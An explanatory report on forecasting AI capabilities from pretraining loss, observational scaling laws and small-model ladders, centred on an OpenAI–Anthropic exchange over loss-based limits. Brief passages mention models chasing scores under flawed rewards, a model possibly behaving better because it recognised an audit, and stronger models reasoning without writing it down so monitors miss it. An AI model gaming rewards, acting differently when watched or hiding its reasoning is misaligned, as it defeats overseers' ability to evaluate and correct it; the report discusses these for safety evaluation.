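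Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found such a jump in cyber capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Most of the benchmarks behind these figures measure how well a model exploits known software flaws. For finding unknown flaws, every source-code benchmark was too easy by June 2026 to measure further improvement. The 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search also rose sharply, so the increase doesn't measure the model's ability.

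The UK's AI Security Institute tracks time horizons for cyber tasks separately, so it doesn't have to infer them from general ability. After testing GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, the institute said it was unclear whether the latest results represented a new, faster trend.

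## Can pretraining loss put different models on one scale?

Benchmarks are of little use to developers once models get nearly every question right, so any scale built from them must be updated regularly. Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem, and a developer can measure it on any model before post-training starts. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and proposed that the industry use loss as a shared measure. Anthropic replied on 4 December, publishing its own losses and giving several reasons not to rely on loss alone.

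### What OpenAI measured

In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. On this view, pretraining creates the model's general ability, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out particular skills. OpenAI tracks this general ability with log-perplexity, another name for loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training.

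Pachocki links particular loss values to new abilities. The table's third column is e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
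| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. This could involve, for example, a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit and no date.

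The expected range of 0.68 to 0.70 may be close. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to the earlier models' losses. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

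Whether the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. Pachocki credits mostly long-term research and computing investments, and to a smaller extent automation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If that explains the faster rate, some of the steep fall in loss is catching up, and extending the trend line would predict losses that are too low.

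Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after the fact, so even an accurate forecast of loss would not show which abilities come with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower loss, since almost everything about the models improves over time. He also notes that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, have similar losses. GPT-5.5 was much stronger, and ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities.

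### Tokenizers and test texts

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one tokenizer averages 3.5 bytes of code per token and another averages 4 (a byte is roughly one character). Two models that assign the same probability to a whole file predict it equally well. But if the model with the first tokenizer has a loss of 0.90, the other has a loss of 0.90 × 4/3.5 = 1.03, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. The difference of 0.13 is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the model that solved open mathematics problems. Measuring per byte removes it:

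bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Both models come out at 0.37 bits per byte.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer fits more code into each token and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's, and the curve would look too flat. This would not affect comparisons among later models if they all use the new tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects more generally that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI's test set is small. A small test set matters less for comparing models than for measuring one model's loss, because all the models are tested on the same text and much of the chance variation cancels out.

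The choice of text is harder to correct for. A developer that trains on more code, or on code written in OpenAI's style, would get a lower loss on this test without necessarily getting better at anything else. Pachocki describes the opposite problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data make their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. He suggests comparing them with modern models on general text. In small-scale experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models with equal loss had similar test scores only when they were trained on the same data. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can learn to predict common mistakes as well as facts.

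### The unknown floor

Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know the loss floor for its own code. He expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that floor, and each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

The corrected Chinchilla fit implies that the loss above the floor shrinks with compute at an exponent of about 0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. The table uses this to show how much the floor could matter for the step from GPT-4 (0.91) to the mathematics model (0.76), and from there to the middle of Pachocki's range (0.69).

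| Assumed floor | Compute for 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute for 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7 times | 3 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times | 25 times |
| 0.65 | 126 times | 294 times |

These figures only illustrate the problem, because the exponent comes from web text and OpenAI has improved its training methods as well as using more compute. Still, with a floor of 0.40 the next step is easier than the last one, and with a floor of 0.65 it is more than twice as hard. The floor affects how far apart two models are, but not which has the lower loss. A forecaster who treats equal falls in loss as equal progress assumes that the floor is far below the models' losses.

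### Capability that loss leaves out

Two products built on the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, however much reinforcement learning sets them apart afterwards. Pachocki includes this in his own list of limits, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capabilities without reducing loss. Kaplan makes it his main objection. He compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's general capability index. 机器之心 and IT之家 report these figures:

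| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models o1 and o3 to work through problems at length. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than the 16-point gap between Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November. GPT-4.5 has the lowest pretraining loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3, so a rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

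The same pattern lasted for years at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI soon retired GPT-4.5, which used ten times more pretraining compute, and the labs turned to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

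In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell about seven times faster than before, but METR did not find a similar speed-up in the capability index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points of AECI and 0.002 of loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, AECI rose by 27 points, to 176.4, while loss fell by 0.141. Converting loss into capability at the first pair's ratio would have predicted a rise of more than 1,500 points for the second. The result also fits poorly with Pachocki's expectation that smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains near the floor, although the index may not capture everything that improved.

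In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that the 2026 mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. If this is right, a forecaster would need to know both a model's loss and how much it gains from longer reasoning.

The timing of these gains also differs between developers. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up in the index was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up, by a factor of about two, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both speed-ups and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, a correction for post-training that fits OpenAI's 2024 models would be wrong for Anthropic's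 models from the same year.

### Gaming the measure

Loss could become less informative if regulators or labs used it as a limit. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its measured loss look worse without weakening the finished model, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding secondary training objectives, or leaving the test text in a format that the model rarely sees in training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a bad value would barely hurt the developer. To do badly on a capability index, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results, and auditors could detect a lie more easily than changes like these. These incentives would distort future figures, but the losses OpenAI and Anthropic have published predate any limit.

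Kaplan also worries that a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning. A lab could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it much harder in that later stage, or move some ordinary text prediction there, where it wouldn't count. Pretraining loss would then predict finished models' performance even less well than it does now. Kaplan thinks this would also be less safe, because intense optimization against a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models earn rewards), and a flaw in even one can cause trouble.

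The evidence for the safety claim is thin. Anthropic ran automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining did better, but Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. Kaplan accepts that this complicates the result.

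OpenAI has the opposite concern, that models with stronger pretraining can reason more without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that this is happening, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He expects monitoring models to improve too. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside evaluators who work inside the labs.

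### Comparing models from one developer

Kaplan still considers loss a much better indicator of capability than total training compute, now that better algorithms account for most of the progress. Anthropic's released figures allow a rough test. In 2026 it released Fable 5 (loss 0.250, AECI score 169.9), Fable 5.1 (0.248, 174.6), Opus 5.5 (0.243, 177.4) and Fable 5.2 (0.237, 179.4). A straight line fitted to these four models rises by 6.5 AECI points for every 0.01 fall in loss. The table compares the line's predictions with the scores of Anthropic's three unreleased models.

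| Unreleased model | Loss | Predicted AECI | Actual AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 179.6 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184.2 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.1 | 186.3 |

All three predictions are too high, by 1.8 to 3.8 points, perhaps because the unreleased models had gone through less post-training, or because the relationship between loss and score flattens. Using loss still helped, since assuming that the November model would match Fable 5.2's score would have given an error of 6.9 points. This was an easy test, because all seven models came from one developer within about half a year, and even the November model's loss is only 0.012 below Fable 5.2's.

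A line based on an earlier period predicts less accurately. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, AECI rose by 29.4 points while loss fell by 0.029. Extending that line to the November model predicts a score of 195, about nine points too high. Loss would have helped a forecaster even less in early 2025, because the three Sonnet models had the same loss but their scores ranged from 130 to 140.5. Loss is most useful for comparing one developer's models on a fixed text while its approach to post-training stays about the same.

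Losses are harder to compare across developers. Claude's run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for the November model, and OpenAI's from 0.99 to 0.732, but Claude's lower numbers don't mean that it predicts text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each lab uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Even the shapes can mislead. Loss fell by 28% at Anthropic and 26% at OpenAI, but these similar drops may not mean similar progress, because the lowest achievable loss may be very different for the two labs' data.

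Microsoft has avoided some of these problems by testing its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test text, with permission. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has a loss of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, puts in the same range as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test text a special case and suggests that other labs may need to report bits per byte on different test texts. The two companies' losses are directly comparable as measures of how well their models predict OpenAI's code. Using them to compare the models' abilities in other areas would also require knowing how much similar code each company trained on and what each did in post-training.

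## Can a new model's easy test scores predict its hard ones?

Losses are hard to compare across developers, but almost every released model has scores on the same few public benchmarks. Tests in which a model works as an agent over many steps are slow and expensive, so Ruan and colleagues proposed predicting a model's scores on them from its scores on quick multiple-choice tests. They call their curves observational scaling laws because fitting them requires testing existing models but not training new ones.

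Each developer releases too few sizes of a model to establish a reliable trend, but together developers have released hundreds of models. Compute is a poor basis for comparing them, as five models from Ruan and colleagues' collection show. HellaSwag tests commonsense and HumanEval tests coding.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 43.9% | 63.8% | 34.2% |
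| OPT 66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27.0% | 76.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 9.3 × 10^22 | 32.1% | 47.2% | 34.1% |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 30.9% | 76.4% | 12.2% |

OPT, Llama 2 and StarCoder took about the same compute to train but have little else in common. Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute, not counting the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

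### From four known scores to a fifth

The method has three equations. The capability equation condenses a model's easy scores into a few capability dimensions, which Ruan and colleagues find by principal component analysis:

S_k = w_k1 × (B_1 − m_1) + w_k2 × (B_2 − m_2) + …

B_1 is the model's score on the first easy benchmark, m_1 is the reference models' average score on it, and w_k1 is that benchmark's weight in dimension k.

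The family line relates each dimension to training compute C, with an intercept ν and a slope θ that belong to the family f:

S_k = ν_fk + θ_fk × log10(C)

The task curve turns the dimensions into a score on the hard task:

log-odds of hard score = α + β_1 × S_1 + β_2 × S_2 + …

α and β are the same for every model, so a forecaster can fit them using models from all families. Only the family line depends on who built the model. Substituting the family line into the task curve gives the ordinary trend for a single family, a straight line of log-odds against log compute with intercept a_f = α + Σβ_k ν_fk and slope b_f = Σβ_k θ_fk. For a finished model with known scores, the forecaster can skip the family line.

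Here is an invented case with four easy benchmarks and two dimensions.

| Benchmark | Reference average | New model | Difference | Weight in S_1 | Weight in S_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Commonsense | 70% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new model has S_1 = 0.40, its general level, and S_2 = 0.10, its lean towards mathematics and coding. Suppose the task curve fitted to the reference models' results on a hard agent test is −2 + 4 × S_1 + 3 × S_2. The new model's log-odds are then −2 + 1.6 + 0.3 = −0.1, which gives a predicted score of 47.5%. A model with scores of 80%, 90%, 50% and 40% has the same average, but its S_2 is −0.10, so its predicted score is 33%.

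Predicting a bigger model that nobody has trained yet is a different problem, because it requires the family line. Suppose the developer plans a version with ten times the compute, and S_2 stays at 0.10. The forecast is 67% if the family's S_1 rises by 0.2 per tenfold increase in compute, and 87% if it rises by 0.5.

### The fit to 77 models

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering knowledge, commonsense, school mathematics, coding, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first of their three dimensions alone explained nearly 80% of the variance, and they describe it as general capability. They describe the second as reasoning, because it contrasts mathematics and coding with commonsense, and the third as mainly programming, because HumanEval has by far the largest weight.

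Within a family, the first dimension follows log compute closely, but the slopes differ fourfold:

| Family | Range of training compute (FLOP) | Slope per tenfold increase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7.2 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Falcon | 2.1 × 10^21 to 3.8 × 10^24 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Pythia | 1.3 × 10^20 to 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
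| OPT | 1.4 × 10^20 to 7.1 × 10^22 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

The line fits Llama 2 perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the line has two free parameters and was fitted to only three models. Some of the spread in slopes probably comes from the tests rather than the training recipes. The dimensions are weighted sums of raw scores, which barely change when models perform near chance. Every Pythia model scores between 24% and 27% on MMLU, which is about chance level, so MMLU adds almost nothing to Pythia's slope, regardless of what the bigger models learned.

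The other dimensions are less regular. For the second, R² is 0.47 for the original Llama, 0.08 for Qwen1.5 and 0.00 for Falcon. The last two values don't necessarily mean a poor fit, since a flat line has an R² near zero even when it fits well. A bigger concern is that this dimension moves in opposite directions with compute in Pythia and Llama 2. This is probably because Pythia's bigger models mostly gain on commonsense (HellaSwag rises from 27% to 70%), while Llama 2 gains only 10 points there and 17 on HumanEval. A family spanning both ranges would presumably follow a bent line, so extending a straight line fitted to one range would give wrong predictions.

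### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the task curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 others. The targets included four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seemed to go suddenly from near-random answers to good ones. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models were already close to perfect. Ruan and colleagues therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter and dropped GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from the easy benchmarks. The typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) on the stronger models were:

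| Task | Predicting from compute | Predicting from three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

These figures also explain the apparent jumps. For a Llama 2 model, the fitted log-odds for subtraction rise by 5.5 per tenfold increase in compute, so going from 10% to 90% takes only about six times as much compute. A developer whose models are ten times apart in compute may never see a score in between. For unscrambling words, the log-odds rise by only 2.0, and the same improvement takes about 160 times as much compute. When dozens of models are plotted on one axis, some fall on the steep part of the curve.

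The number of dimensions matters a great deal. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, the errors were:

| Dimensions | Error on the models in the fit | Error on stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 16.7 |

Adding a fourth dimension improves the fit but makes the forecast much worse. One dimension isn't enough either. For unscrambling words, the general dimension alone had an error of 16 points, worse than predicting from compute. Ruan and colleagues chose three dimensions partly because three did best in most of these experiments, so the errors on stronger models make the method look somewhat better than it is.

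Forecasts were less accurate for some tasks. The one for transliterating English into phonetic symbols missed the trend, and Ruan and colleagues suggest this may be because none of the easy benchmarks covers that skill. They also tried extrapolating from compute within single model families, which they say usually takes at least five models. The forecasts for Qwen1.5 and OPT were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

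### Chain-of-thought gains and agents

A technique that helps small models only a little may help big ones a lot. To predict this, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompting. With x as the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, the fitted log-odds for a Llama 2 model are 1.09x − 4.77 for direct answers and 2.04x − 5.53 with chain of thought. The predicted scores at 10^23 FLOP are 7% for direct answers and 19% with chain of thought. At 10^24 FLOP they are 18% and 64%, so the gain grows from 12 points to 46.

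Self-consistency, which samples five written solutions and combines their answers, adds much less. Its curve is 2.19x − 5.74, compared with 1.97x − 5.58 for one sampled solution, a gain of 4 points at 10^23 FLOP and 11 at 10^24. For both techniques, the typical error on the stronger models was about 7 points when predicting from dimensions and 19 when predicting from compute.

The agent tests used instruction-tuned models, including closed ones whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. Their formula for AgentBench predicts the log-odds of a model's score directly from its scores on seven easy tests. For GPT-4, MMLU (86.4%) contributes 2.0 and HumanEval (87.2%) contributes 2.3. The other five tests together contribute about 1.5, assuming GPT-4 gets 92% on GSM8K. Subtracting the constant 6.37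 leaves about −0.5, which corresponds to a predicted score of 38%.

The typical error on the held-out models was 1.5 points for AgentBench and 6 points for AgentBoard. These forecasts are impressive, but they cover only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Most of the easy scores for these models came from their developers' own reports. Claude 2 had no published score on two of the seven benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues estimated the missing scores from the pattern in the other models. When they fitted the AgentBench curve to only the weaker 80% of models, it underestimated the strongest ones, though the general direction was right.

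### Checks on later models

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on models that did not exist yet. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. On GSM8K, the typical errors were:

| Prompting method | Compute, original models | Compute, with later models | Dimensions, original models | Dimensions, with later models |
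|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 6.1 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Chain of thought | 19.2 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Chain of thought, five samples | 19.5 | 21.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The errors grew, but predictions from dimensions were still more accurate than predictions from compute. The comparison is slightly uneven because models with undisclosed compute appear only in the columns for dimensions. This test is the best evidence for the method, since nobody could have tuned it to models released afterwards. But the test covers about four months, and all the models in it predate the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced with o1.

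Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks. Predictions from dimensions were typically off by 3 points on GPQA, compared with 5 for predictions from compute. The errors were 5 and 11 points on the hardest MATH problems, and 4 and 16 on BBH. The small GPQA error is less impressive because no model scored above about 25% after adjusting for guessing. They left out IFEval and MuSR because the open models did too badly on them.

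An independent check came from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and repeatedly fitted curves to the earlier models to predict the next group. To predict one benchmark, they calculated the first dimension from the other five. The average errors were:

| What the forecaster knows about the model | Typical error (points) |
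|---|---|
| First capability dimension | 6.8 |
| Elo rating from users' votes | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Even a single dimension predicted later models a third better than compute did. The advantage is smaller than in most of Ruan and colleagues' results, perhaps because Pimpale and colleagues used one dimension instead of three and first adjusted each model's compute to account for an inefficient balance of model size and training data. Some of their test periods were only two months long.

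Kearns (2026) is more critical, arguing that principal component analysis treats every score as exact, so its dimensions fit the quirks of the benchmarks at hand and carry over less well to new ones. Kearns's alternative model predicted unseen benchmarks better. Those benchmarks were held-out BBH tasks in a test on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the result is evidence about question-answering and not about agents.

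The S-shaped task curve is an assumption too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on public checkpoints to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. An S-curve that only rises can't fit tasks where larger models do worse. These S-curves predicted accuracy from validation loss, not from other benchmarks, so the result doesn't measure how much error the S-curve adds to Ruan and colleagues' predictions.

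### What the method needs

The target model must already exist and have scores on the easy benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues' main objection is that the method can't forecast a model from a new family until someone has tested members of that family. Using an older family's line ignores later improvements in training, so they expect such forecasts to be too low. Before a new family is trained, a forecaster has to assume its compute efficiency, which means choosing a ν and a θ for each dimension. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) is one of several attempts to model these family differences explicitly.

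The method also needs reference models that have taken both the easy tests and the hard one, though not many. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same GSM8K curves from 12 models as from 47. They chose the 12 with a formula from experimental design that estimates the forecast error from a given selection. The 12 are Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3 in two, DeepSeek-Coder in three and Falcon in four. The mix of strong, weak and specialized coding models is deliberate, because a curve fitted to similar models can't show what each dimension contributes. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 models.

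Some of the reference models must score above chance on the hard task. Ruan and colleagues could often predict the rise in scores from models only slightly above chance, but their 95% intervals were wider when very few models scored above chance, as with the Persian questions. The observed scores still fell within the intervals in the cases they plotted.

Contamination, where a model saw the easy questions during training, inflates the model's scores and distorts every forecast based on them. In the invented example, suppose leaked problems raised the model's coding score from 30% to 50%. The forecast for the hard test would then be 47.5% instead of 31%. Ruan and colleagues list contamination among the things their method doesn't account for. Checking the scores against a private or newly written version of an easy test would help, particularly because Kearns notes that changing the names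 in an arithmetic problem can shift scores a lot.

Ordinary noise can cause similar errors when a task curve has large weights. The formula for three-digit subtraction gives a weight of 34.3 to a multilingual commonsense test, 20.4 to HumanEval and −8.0 to an English commonsense test. One extra percentage point on the multilingual test raises the predicted subtraction score by up to 9 points. Subtraction is unlikely to depend on multilingual commonsense. The easy scores are so strongly correlated that the fit can spread weight among them almost arbitrarily, and the formula may still predict well for models that resemble the reference models. Ruan and colleagues interpret the large HumanEval weights in both agent formulas as evidence that programming ability drives agent performance. That is plausible, but the subtraction formula is a reason to doubt that large weights show which abilities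 a task depends on.

The hardest problem to detect is a task that depends on an ability the easy benchmarks don't measure. Three dimensions can explain 97% of the variance in eight easy tests and still miss the ability that determines scores on the hard test, because the 97% describes only the easy tests. Phonetic transliteration is a mild example. For agents, the missing ability might be recovering from mistakes over a long task, or using more thinking time well. A forecaster can check for this by looking at the task curve's errors on the reference models. If models with nearly equal scores on the three dimensions have very different scores on the hard task, the dimensions are missing something. The check fails when the missing ability is new and none of the reference models has it.

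### Tested models as reference points for safety

People interested in AI risk were extrapolating from tested models before observational scaling laws existed. In a December 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's results to project how future models would do on language benchmarks. In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues forecast the best scores on MATH and MMLU. In 2024, David Owen found that compute predicts average performance across BIG-Bench but not performance on its individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues, from the AI safety organizations Apollo Research and MATS, review this work.

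Ruan and colleagues make the reference models explicit in two ways. They list a few representative models for others to test, and they convert scores to a common unit, the compute that a model from a chosen reference family would have needed to do equally well. In this unit, GPT-4's predicted AgentBench score corresponds to about 10^26 FLOP for a Llama 2 chat model. That is over 100 times what Meta used for the largest Llama 2, so the figure is useful for comparing models but is little evidence of how a Llama 2 of that size would perform.

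Pimpale and colleagues come closest to making such predictions for safety evaluators. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, and obtained scores from METR for eight models on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. For each test they fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score from its Elo rating, so evaluators can forecast a new model's score before running the slow test. They chose Elo over capability dimensions because almost every frontier model has a rating, while benchmark scores are often missing, and because ratings don't hit a ceiling when models master the easy tests. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models rated at the time, so the curve needs updating as that group changes.

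Reference scores are also comparable only if evaluators measure them the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up that Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62% with the best public one, which adds better tools and prompts. The difference is 1.2 log-odds. A model family that gains 0.9 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute would need about 22 times more compute to improve that much. Pimpale and colleagues therefore fitted separate curves for simple and elaborate set-ups. The elaborate curve describes the real frontier better, but nearly every point on it comes from a different set-up.

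## How much can be borrowed from other model families?

Predicting a model's scores on hard tests from its scores on easy ones requires a finished model. A developer deciding whether to train a model has only its planned size and token count, plus results from existing models. The developer can use results from smaller models in the same family, from all public models, or from both through partial pooling. Partial pooling estimates a family's trend from its own data and from the pattern across other families, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

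### Using only the target's siblings

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths per size, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. All 16 had the same architecture and data mixture as the targets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

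The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the two targets' combined compute. The extrapolation was long, since the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the biggest run in the ladder.

The forecast has two steps. First, the Chinchilla formula predicts the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to one benchmark's questions, measured per byte. Then an S-curve converts the task loss L into accuracy:

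accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Bhagia and colleagues fitted a separate S-curve relating loss to accuracy for each benchmark, using about 1,400 checkpoints. They added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to constrain the curve when the small models are too weak to show where it levels off. Predicting loss first matters a great deal, because predicting accuracy directly from model size and tokens gave an average error of over 30 points.

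The table gives the errors as percentages of the true values.

| Benchmark | Loss, 7B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Accuracy, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

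The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. The errors on the first four benchmarks in the table were all within 2 points.

On ARC-Challenge, both steps pushed the predicted score too low. The predicted loss was too high, and the S-curve would have given too low a score even with the correct loss. On BoolQ, which Bhagia and colleagues left out of their main analysis because it was noisy, an 11.4% error in the loss and a 4.3% error in the curve mostly cancelled out, leaving a final error of 1.8%. A small final error therefore doesn't prove that both steps worked.

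Bhagia and colleagues propose a warning sign that a developer can check before training the target model. They measured how much the task loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model varied over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this variability had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation is high mostly because of one benchmark, Winogrande, which had both the highest variability and by far the largest error, at 23.7%. Across the other nine, the correlation is only about 0.33, so the warning sign identifies very noisy benchmarks but only weakly predicts the error on the rest.

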